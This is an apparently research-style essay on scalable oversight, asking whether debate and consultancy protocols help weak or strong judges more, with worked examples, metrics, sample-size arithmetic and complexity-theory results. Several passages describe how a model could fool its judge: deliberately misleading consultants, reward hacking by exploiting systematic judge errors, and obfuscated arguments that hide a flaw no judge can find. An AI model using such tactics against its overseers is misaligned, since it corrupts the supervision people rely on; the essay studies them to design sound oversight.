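# Do scalable oversight protocols help more or less as judges get stronger?

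## Judges, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that still works once models pass human level. A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules for getting such supervision from a weak supervisor, usually by having stronger models present arguments or criticisms to it. The judge is the supervisor who gives the verdict, and can be a person or a language model.

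Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, the best-known protocol, in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a judge who could not have found the answer alone may still recognize which debater has been shown to be lying.

But somebody has to follow the refutation, so how good does the judge need to be? Perhaps a protocol helps more as judges get stronger, because a better judge gets more out of a good argument. Perhaps it helps less, because a better judge needs the argument less. Or both could be true over different ranges: no help for a judge who can't follow anything, none for a judge who would have been right anyway, and some help in between. ("Stronger" is itself ambiguous. It can mean that the judge does the task better,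 or that it evaluates other people's answers better.)

Whether protocols help strong or weak judges more affects where developers should put their effort. If they help strong judges most, a developer who pairs a clever protocol with a weak judge wastes much of the design work, and should improve the two together. If they help weak judges most, a protocol can substitute for a better judge, which is useful when a better judge is expensive or doesn't exist yet. Developers may well face this choice. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that a natural way to build advanced AI is to have the previous generation of model judge the next one during training.

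### One question under six protocols

Suppose a judge has to decide whether 1,003 is a prime number. It isn't, since 17 × 59 = 1,003. The judge can multiply two-digit numbers but would not think of trying 17.

Under *direct answering*, the judge sees only the question and the two possible answers. It tries a few small divisors, finds that none of them works, and answers "prime". Researchers run this condition, which involves no oversight, to learn what the judge can do without help from a stronger model.

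*Assigned consultancy* adds one stronger model, the consultant, which argues for an answer the experimenter assigns. That answer is wrong half the time. If the assigned answer is "not prime", the consultant can point out that 17 × 59 = 1,003, and the judge can confirm this by multiplying. If it is "prime", the consultant can truthfully say that 1,003 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13. A judge who doesn't know to check primes up to 31 (the square root of 1,003 is just under 32) will probably agree, while one who does will notice that the list stops early and, in some versions, can ask the consultant about it.

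In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. A strong model will almost certainly choose "not prime" here, and the judge sees the factorisation. On a question where the consultant is mistaken or is deliberately misleading, the judge sees an equally confident case for the wrong answer, and nobody argues against it.

In *double consultancy*, the judge sees the list of failed divisors and the factorisation together, each written by a different consultant who had not seen the other's work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced this version to isolate the value of rebuttal. The judge can compare both cases, as in a debate, but neither consultant can answer the other. The paper also tested "ensembled" consultancy, in which the judge rates the two cases separately and the experimenter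 averages the ratings.

*Debate* lets the two sides reply to each other. The debater for "not prime" can point out that its opponent's list stops just short of the divisor that matters. The debater for "prime" then has to respond to the factorisation, perhaps by claiming that 17 × 59 is really 1,013. The judge now has to check only one multiplication, which is much easier than answering the original question, though the judge still has to get it right. Irving and colleagues intended debate to narrow questions in this way. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until one debater says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening halfway would have chosen wrongly. The debate follows a single line of argument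 until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, without listing everything relevant to the choice.

Debaters may speak in turn or simultaneously, depending on the format. The judge may also comment or ask questions after each round, in a format that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls interactive debate.

In *proposer-critic debate*, one model, the proposer, gives an answer, a second model, the critic, examines it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. If the proposer says that 1003 is prime, the critic can point out that it equals 17 × 59. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may also agree with the proposer, as it might if the proposer says that 1003 is not prime. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 version, the critic earns its reward only by convincing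 the judge that the solution is wrong, although one of the two prompts they tried tells it to confirm correct solutions.

In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic may agree instead of objecting. One commenter thought the set-up sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than a debate, and argued that the adversarial case is the one that matters for scalable oversight. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal accepted that their format is not adversarial. A judge can do quite well by copying the verdict of a critic that objects only if it sees a problem. If the critic objects to everything, the judge has to look at its reasons, because the objection alone carries no information.

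### Which consultancy?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, for two reasons. The first is to simulate a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF rewards answers that merely sound true, and a consultant assigned to defend a falsehood produces such answers. The second reason is to make the comparison fair. In a debate between two answers, one debater is right and the other wrong, so the judge starts at even odds. Choosing the consultant's side by coin flip gives the judge of a consultancy the same starting odds.

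Choosing the consultant's side by coin flip also makes assigned consultancy easy to beat. A judge who believes everything the consultant says scores 50%, the same as guessing, and Arnesen and colleagues note that many chat models tend to agree with whoever is addressing them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. It also doesn't match real use well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that a person checking a modern model usually knows that it is right most of the time. Deferring to the model then works fairly well on average, and the hard part is spotting its mistakes.

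Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose which side to argue while training it to be as convincing as possible. After training, the side the model picks is the final answer, and no judge needs to hear the argument. There is an argument for doing this even if the model might be scheming. Suppose the judge gives the list of failed divisors a 70% chance of being right and the factorisation 99%. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who hears only the list accepts it, because 70% is more than half. To avoid this mistake, the judge would have to know that a good argument for a correct answer should score higher than 70%. An open consultant that maximises its score picks the factorisation, because 99% is higher than 70%, even if it would prefer to deceive. So open consultancy can work with a worse-calibrated judge than assigned consultancy needs, as long as the judge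 finds the best case for the truth more convincing than the best case for the falsehood.

In a reply to Roger's post, a researcher with a background in scalable oversight saw no reason to expect that condition to hold when a judge hears only one side. A good arguer could give such a judge plausible reasons to think that √3 is rational, or that it is irrational. On this view, the judge learns from comparing the arguments, and a lone expert who wants to deceive will exploit every opportunity open consultancy provides. Roger grants that a judge with no ability to tell good arguments from bad would do better flipping a coin, but answers that there is then no point in consulting the AI. Much of this disagreement seems to be about judge strength, with the two sides imagining different judges or different questions for them.

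Another reply, from a researcher involved in the earlier consultancy experiments, defended assigning the consultant's answer by coin flip. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who defers to it is also right 90% of the time without any supervision, which makes it hard to see what a protocol adds. Starting from even odds makes an effect easier to detect. The researcher argued that the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the models also choose their answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly warns about using judge accuracy as the score, because today's models are truthful enough that simply trusting them can beat real protocols, even though trusting them involves no oversight.

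Both defences seem right for their own purposes. The coin suits an experimenter measuring how much information a judge gets from an opposing speaker, and open consultancy suits someone deciding whether debate is worth running. A reported gain "over consultancy" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which kind was used. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy so that their baseline would lack a critic without also forcing the consultant to argue for false answers. They also ran a barer baseline, opening-only consultancy, in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no further argument for it. This is closest to the ordinary practice of having a model grade an answer.

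The meaning of "open consultancy" has also changed. Roger's open consultant is trained to convince the judge, but Recchia and colleagues note that later studies, including their own, mostly skip this training. For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues (2024) reused the assigned consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have given if asked directly. They built *open debate* the same way, with one debater arguing for the answer the model itself prefers and its opponent having to argue for the other.

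### Information gaps and capability gaps

In most of the early experiments, the judge was weaker only because of an information gap, meaning it had less to read than the debaters. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues describe their weaker models as lacking the text but "otherwise as capable". With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason better or know more.

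The question about 1,003 involves a capability gap. If only the debaters could see the number, it would involve an information gap instead. The judge could not then work out the answer by arithmetic alone, and would depend on what the debaters reveal and on whether it can be trusted. Irving and colleagues recognized this limit, noting that a debate about whether a coin came up heads is not useful if nobody ever reveals the coin. The story experiments therefore mark quotations that match the text word for word, so that the judge has some facts no debater could have invented.

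Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of task, partly because they expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and knowledge, not just in what they have read. A stronger judge narrows a capability gap, and a judge as strong as the debaters closes it, so the judge needs less help as it gets better at using it. An information gap remains however strong the judge is, because the judge still hasn't read the text. Protocols will therefore probably stay useful to strong judges for longer when the gap is in information, and evidence from hidden-text experiments may not apply to capability gaps.

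### How anyone knows whether the judge was right

Testing these protocols requires someone who knows the answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) suggests "sandwiching" a model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from experts. For example, people who can't program might try to get code from a model that is as good as what professional engineers could get from it.

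Bowman and colleagues turned this into a research design in which the experts take no part until the end, when they check the result. In their own simplified experiment, the model stays fixed, the participants can only talk to it, and the answer key of an existing test replaces the experts. Kenton and colleagues (2024), like Khan and colleagues in part of their work, went further and replaced the participants with weaker language models, which is cheaper and makes it easy to swap judges. But such studies can only use questions whose answers somebody already knows.

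### Finished models and models in training

A protocol can be used once, on models that have finished training. The judge hears the arguments and gives a verdict, which does not change the models. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

Irving and colleagues intended debate for training models. The judge's verdicts become rewards, the debaters learn over many rounds what wins, and the trained model can then answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is a current example. A generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge, which is not trained, votes eight times. If six votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The same model plays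 generator and critic, and is trained on the rewards from both roles.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in evaluating finished models, where each mistake means one wrong verdict. In training, a model that finds a systematic mistake is rewarded for exploiting it and learns to do it again, so its reward can climb while its answers get worse, which is known as reward hacking. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to use flawed reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward.

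Most of the research has nonetheless used finished models, which take far fewer resources to study. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call their own tests of these models a proxy, because the theoretical guarantees for debate cover only debaters that have been fully trained on the judge's verdicts. Such tests don't show how well a judge would handle arguments that thousands of rounds of training have fitted to its weaknesses.

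## How to tell whether a gain grows or shrinks

Write A(protocol, j) for the accuracy of judge j under a protocol. The protocol gain from debate is then

G(j) = A(debate, j) − A(baseline, j)

where the baseline can be direct answering or any of the consultancies. Whether debate helps more as judges get stronger depends on how this gain differs between two judges:

interaction = G(strong) − G(weak)

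Debate and judge strength are complements if the interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. We can also calculate the interaction by grouping the same four accuracies by protocol. It is then the improvement from replacing the weak judge with the strong one under debate, minus the improvement from the same replacement under the baseline. A developer with money for a better judge may prefer this version because it shows how much more the better judge helps when debate is in use.

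A threshold is a level of judge strength below which, or above which, the gain is about zero. Complements, substitutes and thresholds can all lie on one curve. Suppose a judge can solve a share s of a set of two-answer questions and guesses the rest, so it gets (1 − s)/2 of them wrong, and that debate corrects a share s of those errors, because better judges follow arguments better. The gain is then s(1 − s)/2. It is zero at s = 0, where the judge can't follow the arguments, and at s = 1, where there are no errors to correct. It is 8 points at s = 0.2, 12.5 points at s = 0.5 and 8 points at s = 0.8. An experimenter would therefore find complements with judges at 0.2 and 0.5, substitutes with judges at 0.5 and 0.8, and no interaction with judges at 0.2 and 0.8. It takes at least three judges to see a rise and fall, and probably several more to locate a threshold.

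### Points, errors and odds

Suppose debate raises a weak judge's accuracy from 60% to 70% and a strong judge's from 85% to 92%. Whether the gain is larger or smaller for the strong judge depends on the scale used to measure it.

| Scale | Weak judge | Strong judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 7 | Substitutes |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 47% | Complements |
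| Log-odds gained | 0.44 | 0.71 | Complements |

The weak judge's errors per hundred questions fell from 40 to 30, and the strong judge's fell from 15 to 8. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. That ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.3 for the weak judge and from 5.7 to 11.5 for the strong one.

The best scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit someone who can run a fixed number of debates and wants to correct as many verdicts as possible. The share of errors removed suits someone worried about the mistakes that remain. Log-odds suit someone asking whether a debate gave both judges equally strong evidence, because under Bayes' rule a piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds of a belief whatever its starting probability. Applying this to accuracy over many questions is only an approximation. Evidence that adds 0.5 to the log-odds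 would take a judge from 50% to 62%, from 70% to 79%, or from 90% to 94%. The evidence is equally strong each time, but the gain shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4, which looks like a clear case of substitutes.

Part of the reason is a ceiling effect. A judge who is already right 95% of the time can't gain more than 5 points, so gains must shrink near the top even if strong judges use arguments well. Measuring gains as the share of errors removed corrects for this, but that measure is unstable when few errors are left. For example, a judge who goes from three mistakes to two has removed a third of them. The real ceiling may also be lower than 100%, because some questions have faulty answer keys or no argument that could settle them. With a ceiling of 95%, debate in the example would close 29% of the weak judge's gap to that ceiling and 70% of the strong judge's.

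A gain keeps its sign, or stays at zero, on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. If debate helps a weak judge and harms a strong one, debate and judge strength are substitutes on all of these scales. Claims about thresholds and reversals therefore depend less on the choice of scale than claims that one positive gain is larger than another.

### Gain over what?

The baseline has its own relationship with judge strength, and this can decide the sign of the interaction. Here are some invented accuracies for two judges:

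| | Weak judge | Strong judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 68% | 80% | +12 |
| Direct answering | 58% | 82% | +24 |
| Assigned consultancy | 55% | 62% | +7 |
| Gain over direct answering | 10 | −2 | −12 |
| Gain over assigned consultancy | 13 | 18 | +5 |

The same debates show opposite trends depending on the baseline. Debate's gain over direct answering shrinks as judges get stronger and eventually becomes a loss, so debate is a substitute for judge strength. Its gain over assigned consultancy grows, which makes it a complement by that measure. Debate can also beat one baseline and lose to the other in practice. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself on questions it could see in full, did better than under assigned consultancy but worse than when answering directly.

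A third possible baseline, and a hard one to beat, is the score a judge would get by always accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so any participant who always accepted its answer, expert or novice, would have scored 75%. Because this baseline is the same for all judges, any protocol under which better judges score higher will appear to help them more, even if they would have scored just as well without it.

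### When most answers are correct

In proposer-critic debate and open consultancy, a judge who accepts every answer can score well above 50%, because a good model is usually right.

Suppose a judge reviews 100 proposed answers, of which 80 are correct. Working alone, it accepts all 100 and scores 80%. With a critic's help, it accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 78%, a protocol gain of −2 points, even though it now catches most of the errors instead of none.

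Several measures avoid this problem to different degrees:

- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects.
- *Youden's J* is the sum of those two shares minus 1. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth and 1 for a perfect judge.
- *Macro-F1* uses precision and recall. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score for that verdict. Macro-F1 averages it with the F1 score for the verdict "wrong".
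- The *Matthews correlation* is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth, with each coded as 0 or 1. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, it equals (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). For a judge who always gives the same verdict the formula is undefined, and the usual convention is to count it as 0.

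| Measure | Alone, 80% of answers correct | With critic, 80% correct | With critic, 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates as before, but half of the answers are now wrong. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J don't change, while macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation rise even though the judge hasn't improved. This matters when a comparison of judges mixes question sets or proposers of different ability. Even on identical answers, the measures weight the two kinds of error differently and can differ on which judge gained more. The use of macro-F1 has already led to a dispute over one set of proposer-critic results. Reporting the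 two rates separately shows whether a stronger judge catches more errors or just rejects more answers.

### How many questions, and how many judges?

An interaction, meaning the difference between two judges' gains, is much harder to measure than a gain. Suppose each combination of judge and protocol has 128 independent questions, the number Kenton and colleagues sampled for each of their nine tasks. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.4 points when p is near 50%. A gain is the difference between two accuracies, so its standard error is √2 times larger, about 6.3 points. The interaction involves four accuracies, so its standard error is about 8.8 points, and its 95% confidence interval would extend about 17 points in each direction.

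The interaction in the earlier example was −3 points. The standard error is lower there, at 7.1 points, because the accuracies are further from 50%, but it is still more than twice the size of the interaction. An experimenter would need about 5,700 independent questions per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level. More generally, detecting an interaction half as large as the gain takes about eight times as many questions per cell as detecting the gain.

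Checking which judges show a significant gain can't replace the calculation. With 128 questions per cell, a gain of 13 points is just significant and a gain of 9 points isn't. But the 4-point difference between them has a standard error of 8.8 points, so it is hardly evidence that the protocol helped one judge more. A nonsignificant gain also doesn't establish a threshold in judge strength, because a measured gain of zero with a standard error of 6.3 points is compatible with a true gain of 10 points.

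Using the same questions in every cell usually makes the estimates much more precise. Some questions are hard for every judge under every protocol, and this shared difficulty cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from another on the same question. If results in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a gain falls from 6.3 to 4.4 points and that of the interaction from 8.8 to 6.3. To get this benefit, the experimenter has to analyse the data as pairs, which for a single gain means counting the questions on which the protocol changed the result. If debate corrects 20 of a judge's 128 verdicts and spoils 8, the gain is 9.4 points with a standard error of about 4. The two counts also help explain a gain near zero, which could mean that the judge ignored the debate or that it was persuaded equally often in both directions.

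Pooling tasks also reduces the standard error. Kenton and colleagues had five text-only tasks without an information gap, which together give 640 questions per cell and an interaction standard error of about 4 points before any pairing. However, more questions can't make up for having too few judges. With one weak judge and one strong judge, even a precisely measured interaction might come from a difference other than strength, such as which company trained each judge or how readily each agrees with a confident speaker.

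### Stronger in what sense?

A judge can become stronger because it is a larger model, has more time to reason, has more to read or has had better training. It also becomes stronger relative to the debaters if they get weaker. These changes need not all affect the protocol gain in the same way. For example, letting the judge read a hidden text removes an information gap that better reasoning would not.

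Training a judge could increase or decrease the gain. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning had prepared their judges better for direct questions than for debates, and they suggest fine-tuning judges on debates. A judge trained that way might improve under debate but not at direct answering, which would increase the gain. When Kenton and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step before the verdict, accuracy tended to fall or stay about the same, so more reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge stronger. They guess that weak judges were relying on their own reasoning and disregarding better reasoning from the debaters.

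The usual design, which keeps the debaters fixed and varies the judge, has a further confound. As the judge improves, its gap to the debaters shrinks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap. Separating them would require a grid of judges and debaters in which some pairs have the same gap at different levels of ability.

The most convenient measure of a judge's strength is its accuracy when answering directly, but the gain is calculated by subtracting that same accuracy. A judge that guesses well on the direct questions by luck will seem both stronger and less helped by the protocol, so chance alone can make the gain appear to shrink as judges get stronger. Measuring strength on separate questions avoids this.

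Another option is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a related scale by Ho and colleagues (2025), the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines around 40 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. But such a scale helps here only if generally capable models are also good judges.

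*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while the models scored between about 41% and 60%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, did better than guessing could explain, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Fable 5, were near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

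More reasoning again had uneven effects. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 went from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but no other model they tried improved in both test formats. Reversing the order of the proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

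The benchmark provides some evidence that a newer or more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge, at least of research proposals. Its evidence about how any two models compare is much weaker, because with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. It also defines the correct answer by human preference, and the humans had help. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. A commenter there doubted that either side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, estimating that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and noting that the models couldn't search the web. Because the benchmark involves no oversight protocol, it can help rank judges but doesn't show how much each would gain from a debate.

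### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

All of the measures so far score the judge's verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, score the incentive that those verdicts create for the model under supervision. They run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false answer. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p(false) the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

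ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to sum to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under assigned consultancy this judge would do no better than guessing, but the ASD is positive, consistent with Roger's point that a model trained to be believed would still choose the truth. A judge that trusts everything has an ASD of zero, no matter how accurate the model is.

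The measure also makes different protocols comparable. In a debate where two identical models speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so p(false) = 1 − p(true) and the ASD is the judge's log-odds on the true answer. Under direct answering, the ASD is the log-odds the judge reaches alone, because a model rewarded for agreeing with such a judge does best by saying what the judge already believes. To study judge strength, one could replace accuracy with ASD in the interaction formula.

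Whether the gain grows or shrinks would still depend on the scale, though. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report their results with a squared-error version of the measure to avoid infinite scores. It simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). Suppose the percentages in the earlier example are the probabilities that two judges give to the true answer before and after a simultaneous debate. The weak judge gains 0.44 and the strong judge 0.71 in the logarithmic version, but they gain 0.40 and 0.28 in the squared-error version. Debate and judge strength are therefore complements under the logarithmic version but not under the squared-error version.

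Their own experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with a calculator available to some of the stronger models but never to the judge. Debate produced the largest ASD. Consultancy did worse than direct answering, and worse than a version in which the judge read a single argument and could not reply. They suspected that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The models lied only because they were told to, so the results depend on those lies resembling the lies of a model that deceives without being told to. The experiment also doesn't show how the incentive changes with judge strength, because it varied the models making the arguments and used GPT-4o mini as the only judge.

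## What theory predicts about the judge's part

The original case for debate rests on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one model gives it a solution, it can also decide those in NP, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Letting a second model object to the solution adds another level of problems the judge can decide, and so does each further reply. If the number of replies can also grow polynomially, and both debaters play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play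 in any game of limited length.

### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are up to 1,000. Alice claims 170, but there are 168. She has to split her total into a count up to 500 and a count above it. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that count, and after about ten rounds she is left defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 703 is prime. The judge finds that 703 = 19 × 37, and Bob wins. A debate about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 rounds.

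The judge only has to check that Alice's two counts add up to her total in each round, and then test whether one number is prime. It doesn't need to know how many primes there are. But it has to do both checks correctly. If it mistakes 703 for a prime, Alice wins with a false count, however well Bob argued. In their proof, Irving and colleagues can choose a judge that suits each problem and never makes a mistake, but developers can't choose human judges this way.

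Irving and colleagues conclude that there must be a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit how well debate works in practice. They don't know whether people are above it. If people are not, they suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training them. The theorem also implies that debate's gain over direct answering should jump at the threshold and then gradually shrink as judges improve. Debate doesn't help judges below the threshold. Above it, better judges are more accurate when answering alone but not under debate, because accuracy there is already as high as the debaters can make it.

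Checking a single step may be harder than it sounds. In another of their examples, the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long, but the judge only has to decide whether a statement about "free functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who knows basic logic but has never heard of a functor could do this, though Irving and colleagues expect the idea to make readers uneasy. They also imagine a judge who can follow only three of a debate's 100 statements at a time. The theorem still holds for that judge, but they suspect that people working this way would make more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite some evidence for this from 2020 experiments by William Saunders and others, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

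Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with two image classifiers as judges. One had to recognize a handwritten digit from four of its pixels, the other from six. Without debate, the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. In one version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start. In the other, the liar won if the judge gave any wrong answer.

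| | Four-pixel judge | Six-pixel judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed | 59.7% (+11.5) | 74.4% (+15.0) |
| Debate, liar committed | 85.2% (+37.0) | 88.9% (+29.5) |

If we measure a judge's strength by its accuracy on random pixels, the stronger judge gained more percentage points from debate when the liar was free to adapt, but the weaker judge gained more when the liar had to commit. Changing that one rule turned debate and judge strength from complements into substitutes by this measure. With a committed liar, though, debate removed about the same share of each judge's errors, 71% for the weaker judge and 73% for the stronger one. The direction could well change again with other judges, since the experiment had only two. It also doesn't isolate judge strength, because the stronger judge saw longer debates.

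### When nobody can find the flaw

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake, but real debaters may not be able to. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that the number has a factor, but the test doesn't reveal the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. He almost certainly guesses wrong, so the debate ends with the judge correctly confirming that some number is not a factor, and Alice wins.

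This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A better judge does not protect against it, since the judge in the example checks the last step perfectly and still reaches the wrong verdict nearly every time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

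One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob then points to a step he thinks is wrong. An honest debater can win this way with an amount of work only slightly greater than the length of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed stays constant as the argument gets longer. But the method works only for arguments that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works.

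The human judgments in this protocol may be noisy. For example, a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn might exclude one as flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. The number of ratings needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in such judgments, but not directly on the length of the review. Even at a low sensitivity, where shifting every judgment by one percentage point moves the final answer's probability by at most one point, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples. A tighter proof could presumably show that far fewer are enough.

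Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, doesn't require the whole argument to be written out. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she has hidden one false claim among ten and neither of them can find it, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gets little reward. Bob can do this with not much more computing power than Alice has.

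The price is that some correct arguments lose too. Honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ: if each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that depends on all of ten claims has a ρ of 10. The reward that an honest Alice can be sure of shrinks with every level of the debate. After three levels of subdivision it is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. (These guarantees come from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.)

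Prover-estimator debate uses human judgment only in the final round, where both debaters' rewards depend on how well they predicted it. If people consistently get a certain kind of question wrong, the debaters learn to predict the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that human judgments define what is correct in both protocols. We can therefore use the theorems to work out how often a developer must consult the judge, but not how much accuracy is lost when the judge is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the size of that loss as an open problem in 2023.

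### How little a judge can read

Part of a judge's strength is how much it can read and keep track of. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. The paper treats a problem as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that location and Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, then checks whether the values are consistent. For a circuit of s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. A judge could therefore oversee a computation with a trillion gates by reading 43 bits, 40 of which give the location.

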